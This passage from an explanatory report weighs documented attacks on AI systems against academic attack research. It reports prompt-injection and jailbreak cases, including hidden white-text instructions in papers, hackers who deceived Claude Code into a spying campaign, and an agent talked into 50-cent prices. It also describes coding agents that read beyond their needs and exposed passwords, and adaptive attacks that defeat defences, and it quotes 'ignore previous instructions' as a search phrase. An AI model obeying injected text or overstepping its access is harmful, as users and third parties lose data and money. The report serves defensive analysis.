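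Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports further demonstrations, in which four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. News coverage often calls such findings "attacks", which makes it hard to tell how much crime there is. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists demonstrations alongside incidents of real misuse. Leaks from Slack's AI assistant in 2024 and from an assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025 were both demonstrations by security researchers.

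Other entries on the list involve people who wanted something:

- In 2023, a user told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, and it accepted one dollar for a new car as a "legally binding offer". The vendor withdrew the chatbot.
- In 2024, members of a Telegram group got around the filters on Microsoft Designer, an image generator, to make fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift. One post had 45 million views.
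- In 2025, it emerged that researchers at 14 universities had hidden instructions in their own papers, in white text, telling AI reviewers to be positive.
- Also in 2025, state-sponsored hackers persuaded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that they worked for a legitimate security firm. The agent then did 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

The image-filter and Claude Code cases are jailbreaks with serious consequences, so researchers were right that jailbreaks matter. But the hackers jailbroke Claude Code by lying to it, and nothing on the list suggests that any attacker needed gradients. The jailbreaks also harmed third parties rather than Microsoft or Anthropic. A bank ranking threats to its own chatbot has little reason to put jailbreaks near the top, even if a criminal later uses a jailbroken agent to break into the bank.

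Such a break-in uses AI as a tool rather than targeting an AI system. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an AI agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The bank should worry about such attacks too, but better passwords and faster software updates would help more than a robust fraud classifier.

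### Leaks without an attacker

Employees can expose data to a chatbot without an attacker being involved. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 601 used chatbots at work.

About 49% of the people who used chatbots at work entered sensitive information without always disguising it first, and 19% never disguised it. More than 92% never entered passwords, bank account numbers or passport numbers. Over half of all respondents didn't know that a chatbot's provider could use their conversations to improve its models.

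The survey also covered behaviour that makes indirect prompt injection possible. At work, 39% had given a chatbot material that someone else had created, 24% had connected it to other programs such as email or a calendar, and 12% had done both. That last group is the most exposed to an invoice containing hidden instructions. Grosse and Ebert conclude that academic threat models "might manifest in the wild", but the survey did not measure harm. Most documents from other people are harmless, so an employee who uploads one to a connected chatbot has taken a risk but may not have suffered a loss.

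About a quarter of the respondents had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. Roughly equal numbers did so for fun, to test its limits, and to get information. One tried because the chatbot would not describe a gory scene for a book they were writing. A count of attempted jailbreaks would therefore be a poor measure of crime.

AI agents can also leak data by accident. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. It then read far more of the computer's settings than it needed and exposed working passwords. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, so it benefits from a large number, and the count doesn't show how many agents worked without trouble.

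These accidents are safety failures in the sense used earlier, so attack papers would leave them out by definition. For a manager who ranks data leakage first, it hardly matters whether a criminal or a missing file caused the leak. The accidents also support the concern about excessive permissions, since an assistant can't expose a password it has no permission to read.

### Copied models and corrupted data

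The system prompt of a commercial AI product is easy to copy through the product's interface. Serpa and colleagues describe public GitHub collections of system prompts that people extracted from more than 30 products by talking to them. More than 137,000 users have bookmarked these collections. In the researchers' own test, an AI agent guided by a person tried to get 363 language models to reveal a secret code in the system prompt, and 296 did. The test counted a model even if it revealed the code only once, and the code was a meaningless string. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would regularly give away a customer's details, but a company that puts a password in its system prompt should expect users to extract it.

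Copying what a model can do, as the dishonest merchant did with the fraud classifier, takes more work. AI companies have accused each other of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI, for example, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because the queries look like those of an ordinary paying customer, and the evidence is in the logs of a company that competes with the accused.

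Model theft came last in the financial-sector survey, but the few companies that develop leading models have a lot to lose from it. Unusually, the method these companies complain about is close to the one in the research papers.

Known cases of poisoning are much simpler than the published attacks. Twitter users corrupted Tay by talking to it, and the resentful workers corrupted a model by labelling data badly. In both cases the system's owner had invited them to contribute. Under a broader definition that includes manipulated data in a running workflow, the 1,521 promotional injections that Khodayari and colleagues found would also count as poisoning. Those injections could also affect training, since many developers train language models on text from Common Crawl, but neither Google nor Khodayari's team tested whether they do.

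### Microsoft's red team

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team, which imitates attackers to find weaknesses, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products that use generative AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists eight lessons from this work, including "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

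The testers found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the request came as text, but often complied when they wrote it on an image. In another operation, they combined several handwritten prompt injections to extract private user data from a product.

Ordinary security flaws turned up too. A video-processing product relied on an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw, unrelated to the language model. An attacker could have used it to reach Microsoft's internal resources by uploading a malicious file. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that discussions of AI security often overlook such weaknesses, though practitioners had raised them in the earlier surveys.

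This is good evidence about how products fail, but only indirect evidence about criminals. The team doesn't report how many operations tried gradient-based methods, so nobody can compare success rates. It also recommends simple techniques because real attackers are likely to use them, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues in support, so the agreement between the two papers is not fully independent. Siva Kumar, who led the 2020 Microsoft interviews, is also a co-author.

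One of the team's observations does concern people outside Microsoft. Handwritten jailbreaks circulate on internet forums much more widely than strings computed with gradients, despite the attention researchers have paid to methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that jailbreaking most models takes little effort, so few people have a reason to use a method that takes more.

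### What incident records miss

The searches for real attacks were better at finding crude ones. The phishing study looked at pages that a detector classified with low confidence, and the web studies looked for familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". These searches would have missed an attacker whose page the detector classified as legitimate with high confidence, or one who worded an injection like a normal business request.

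Records of observed attacks can greatly understate the share of sophisticated ones if these are harder to detect. Suppose attackers make 900 crude attempts and 100 sophisticated ones, and investigators find half of the crude attempts but only 2% of the sophisticated ones. The record will then contain 450 crude attacks and 2 sophisticated ones, so sophisticated attacks will seem to make up about 0.4% of the total when their true share is 10%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can correct the record for them. Most attackers probably still use simple methods, since these take less effort and often work, but the observed share of sophisticated attacks is probably too low.

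Reporting rules also bias the record. Under European law, a company generally has to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, which is how the Spanish case came to light. A bank whose fraud classifier missed fraudulent payments may have no similar duty to explain how the fraudsters did it, and it has good reason not to, because a public explanation would help others do the same. Data leaks will therefore appear in the record more often than evasion or model stealing, even if all three are equally common. This partly explains why the record seems to support practitioners' ranking.

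Researchers build their reputations by publishing the flaws they find, which is one reason the public record of prompt injection against company assistants contains so many demonstrations. A criminal who found EchoLeak first would have had good reason to keep it secret, and the victims might not have noticed the attack, since it was designed to leave no visible sign in Copilot's answer.

Investigators who have the malicious input may still be unable to tell how the attacker made it. A phisher might blur a logo because it worked last time, or because an optimisation program found that blurring lowered the detector's score, and the resulting pages could be identical. A gibberish string at the end of a prompt is stronger evidence of optimisation, but an attacker can copy one from a forum without computing anything. Apruzzese and colleagues were confident that the phishers in their sample had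 used simple tricks, but they admitted that they couldn't prove it. Forensic methods for this problem are new, and for now investigators can be certain only if the attacker tells them.

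## The case for studying attacks that nobody is known to use

Research on gradient attacks could be worth doing even if no criminal ever uses one. Its supporters have several reasons for thinking so, some much better than others.

### Testing a defence

An attack that gets through a defence 95% of the time shows that the defence's worst-case failure rate is at least 95%, even if no criminal ever tries the attack. A failed attack shows much less, because someone may later find a better one. Only a proof, such as a robustness certificate, can put a maximum on the failure rate.

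Weak tests can therefore make a poor defence look good. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but such tests typically use a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack not tailored to the defence. The paper used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes tactics. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

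The table shows their results for seven defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads data that an attacker may have tampered with. The fixed attack is a single template supplied with AgentDojo. In the adaptive attack, a language model made up to 800 tries per task and kept revising its best attempts.

| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
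|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the outside data) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
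| MELON (runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A company that relied on this test would have concluded that the model needed no protection, but the adaptive attack succeeded in three-quarters of the tasks. PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed.

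These results support studying strong attacks, but not gradient attacks in particular. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend other methods. They used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, where the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and an attacker trained by trial and error succeeded 98% of the time.

More than 500 people also attacked the agents in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each one, while the program succeeded in 69%. But this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

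Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections by having it compete against defending models. On scenarios from an earlier contest, the model found working attacks much more often than the human contestants had, though the team notes that people may still think of kinds of attack it would miss.

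GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. That result is weaker evidence of robustness than a low success rate for a new attacker would be. The human contestants' old attacks also failed against GPT-5.6, but replaying them is the kind of fixed test that Nasr and others had criticised. *AutoPI* (2026) adds that even an adaptive test can overstate robustness if it leaves out a whole technique.

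A strong test can also show which defences are worth using. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine set-ups that faced more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive program. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each response before the user received it, no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. A bank could use this result even if it didn't expect any criminal to be so persistent.

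However, worst-case figures can mislead a buyer, because most attackers are less skilled than the worst case assumes. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 injected instructions, 980 crude and 20 skilled, all of which would work without a filter. If a filter stops 95% of the crude ones and 10% of the skilled ones, 49 crude and 18 skilled instructions get through. The worst-case failure rate, measured on the skilled instructions, is 90%, but the filter stops 93% of all the attacks.

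Some of the competition results fit this objection. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of contestants' submissions worked with no defence, but only 0.4% worked against MELON, which looked nearly useless in the adaptive test. Other defences gave the opposite result. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. Contestants' effort varied, so these comparisons are rough.

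The bank's 93% would also no longer hold if a skilled attacker published a working injection and everyone else copied it, because about 900 of the 1,000 would then get through. The average rate measures how a defence is doing against today's attackers, but a bank also needs the worst-case rate to see how much could change without anyone inventing a new technique. Attack papers usually provide only the worst-case rate.

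### Kerckhoffs's principle

Worst-case tests often assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing a whole system after its design leaks is slow and expensive. The army may also not find out about the leak in time.

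The assumption is accurate for an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. A company can still keep its own instructions and filters secret, but it can't make the parameters secret again.

The assumption fits a hidden spam filter less well. Spammers on Facebook, for example, get confusing feedback and know far less than the attacker in a white-box paper. If a company also retrains its filter every week, the parameters work a little like a key, because stolen knowledge of them soon goes out of date.

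Keeping a classifier's parameters secret protects it less well than a secret key protects a cipher. Knowing how a good cipher works doesn't help anyone guess the key, whereas an attacker who knows how a classifier works can train a similar one and practise on it. A filter's answers also reveal information about it. The defence MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden instruction, but secrecy helped only a little. Attacks on one model succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, is still good advice for filter designers, even though the typical spammer doesn't know that much.

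### A weakness in Gmail

A gradient attack has worked against Gmail, which has a very large number of users. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments for malware. Google had given permission, and most of the team worked there.

Gmail first checks a file for signs of known malware. It then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Gmail identifies file types partly with Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. The researchers fooled Magika rather than the malware scanners, so that a malicious PDF would go to a scanner designed for another file type.

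At the time, Google used the same parameters in Gmail as in the public release of Magika, so this was a white-box attack on a real product. The researchers adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method best known for jailbreaks, to choose which bytes to change. By changing 13 bytes, they fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common file formats, while keeping each file valid.

The 90% applies only to Magika. For Gmail as a whole, the researchers report a single demonstration, in which they sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. They had to remove the ".pdf" ending because Gmail seems to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The altered file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but a victim using another system might have had to restore the ending first.

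The team then looked for a defence that would work even if attackers could study the public version. Retraining Magika from a different random starting point cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%. But attackers who trained several substitute models could bring the rate most of the way back up. Training Magika on attacks made it less accurate on ordinary files.

The most effective defence uses a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble the file's bytes before Magika reads them. The key is the kind of changeable secret that Kerckhoffs recommended. An attacker who knew the design and trained 512 substitute models with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put it into Gmail.

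The 20% figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a malware author has no reason to change only 50 bytes. Nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that most common formats leave more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 free to change. They acknowledge that the defence can fail against someone who changes many bytes, even at random. It also doesn't stop an attacker who tests files on Gmail itself instead of on a substitute. The defence does remove most of the advantage that the public version gave attackers, which was its purpose.

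An attacker might have found this weakness without gradients. In an appendix, the researchers imagine one who tries random changes and keeps the best. They don't give a success rate, but a rough calculation suggests that the method could work. Each of the 1,536 bytes has 255 other possible values, so there are 1,536 × 255 = 391,680 ways to change one byte. An attacker could try all of them, keep the best and repeat. Thirteen rounds would take about 5.1 million runs of a small, free model. One computer could manage that, so gradients mainly reduce the number of runs needed.

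The researchers needed to know how Gmail's parts fit together, but they didn't need gradients, to see that the file sorter might be easier to fool than the malware scanner. The study shows that attacks on models can matter in real products, but it provides less support for the field's focus on gradients. It is also only one case, and the researchers don't report that any criminal had used the weakness.

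Other attack research has affected products. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2.

### Early warning

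Another argument for attack research is that it gives defenders time to prepare. To count as an early warning, a paper should appear before the real attacks and lead defenders to do something useful. It should also describe the same mechanism as those attacks, not just use the same term (such as "poisoning"), and assume an attacker with similar access.

By this standard, poisoning research did not prepare Microsoft for Tay, the chatbot it released in 2016. Research on attacks against machine learning was more than a decade old by then, but someone with some experience of Twitter could have warned, without any optimisation, that strangers would teach the chatbot to be abusive. Workers who sabotage labels are a closer match to the research, since researchers have long studied false labels, but the remedy is mostly to supervise those workers in the ordinary way.

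Model stealing is a better candidate. Researchers copied a credit-risk model through its public interface years before AI companies accused each other of copying language models. In both cases, the attackers sent queries like any paying customer. But copying a small classifier is much easier than training a language model on another model's answers, and the companies' complaints suggest they could not prevent the copying.

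Indirect prompt injection is the strongest example. Greshake and others described it in 2023, about two years before researchers found EchoLeak, which used the same mechanism and required the same access, in Microsoft's assistant. The warning gave defenders time to prepare. A defence called Spotlighting appeared in 2024, and OpenAI began training its models against such attacks before searches of the public web had found much serious data theft by this method. But defenders did not yet have a reliable defence. Spotlighting did badly against adaptive attackers, and the warning did not keep the flaw out of Microsoft's product.

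Forecasts of attacks can also be badly wrong, and such failures should be counted alongside the successful warnings. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 prediction by the consultancy Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The known incidents come nowhere near that share.

A published attack can also help criminals prepare. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping their results secret would have been more dangerous, because companies would have kept trusting weak defences. The Gmail team published its defence but withheld the attack code. This seems a sensible compromise when one company can fix the product for everyone, but it works less well for open-weight models, since nobody can update every downloaded copy.

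### Cheaper attacks

The argument that attackers will keep to simple methods assumes that difficult ones are expensive. In the 2022 Twitter argument, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos said the expensive part was building a tool that produces many varied attacks. AI agents can now do much of this work. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which has no special training in writing injections, roughly matched human testers with one attempt and did better when it could practise on the target. A criminal would not need to repeat GPT-Red's training, which took about as much computation as a late stage of training one of OpenAI's main models.

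In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained another automated attacker. It needs only to send queries and read the replies, so keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Leading defences remained vulnerable to it on 13 sets of tests.

Ordinary software gives some idea of what happens when flaws become easier to find. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report, counts 100,222 publicly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck, the security company that made the 2026 count, credits AI with most of the flaws now appearing. Yet the share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

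This is evidence against the idea that attackers will use whatever researchers find. Attackers have far more flaws than they need, and most are probably not worth exploiting. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, similarly reported in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

Even at a steady 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would have risen with the total, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Other counts are smaller but also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, gives Google's figures of 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the US government's list by 27 November 2026, 45% more than its figure for 2025.

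The 1.4% figure is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both totals, deliberately does not divide one by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number recorded without changing what attackers do. Lists of exploited flaws also miss cases. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck put decoy copies of a medical-records program online. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of their registration, but none of the five was on the government's list.

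These attackers probably learned from the disclosures, which are meant to help defenders. Google's analysts say that criminals are getting better at using AI to study published fixes and then attack systems whose owners have not installed them. AI makes research easier to copy, but these criminals are still using known flaws in ordinary software. Defenders are struggling to keep up with such flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that an Anthropic model had found.

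Cheaper expertise also doesn't necessarily make attackers switch methods, because AI makes simple attacks cheaper too. Suppose blurring a logo costs a phisher $10 and fools the detector 20% of the time, or $50 per success. An optimised attack costs $2,000 and works 90% of the time, or about $2,222 per success. If AI cuts those costs to $2 and $20, blurring is still cheaper, at $10 per success compared with about $22 for the optimised attack.

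Now suppose the company improves its detector until blurring works only 2% of the time. Each success by blurring then costs $100, so the phisher should switch to optimisation, which costs about $22 per success. The improvement has raised the phisher's cost per success only from $10 to about $22. Before AI cut the costs, it would have raised it from $50 to $500, because the phisher would have had no cheaper alternative. Defending against simple attacks therefore protects the company less than it used to, even though the phisher was using only simple attacks when the company improved its detector.
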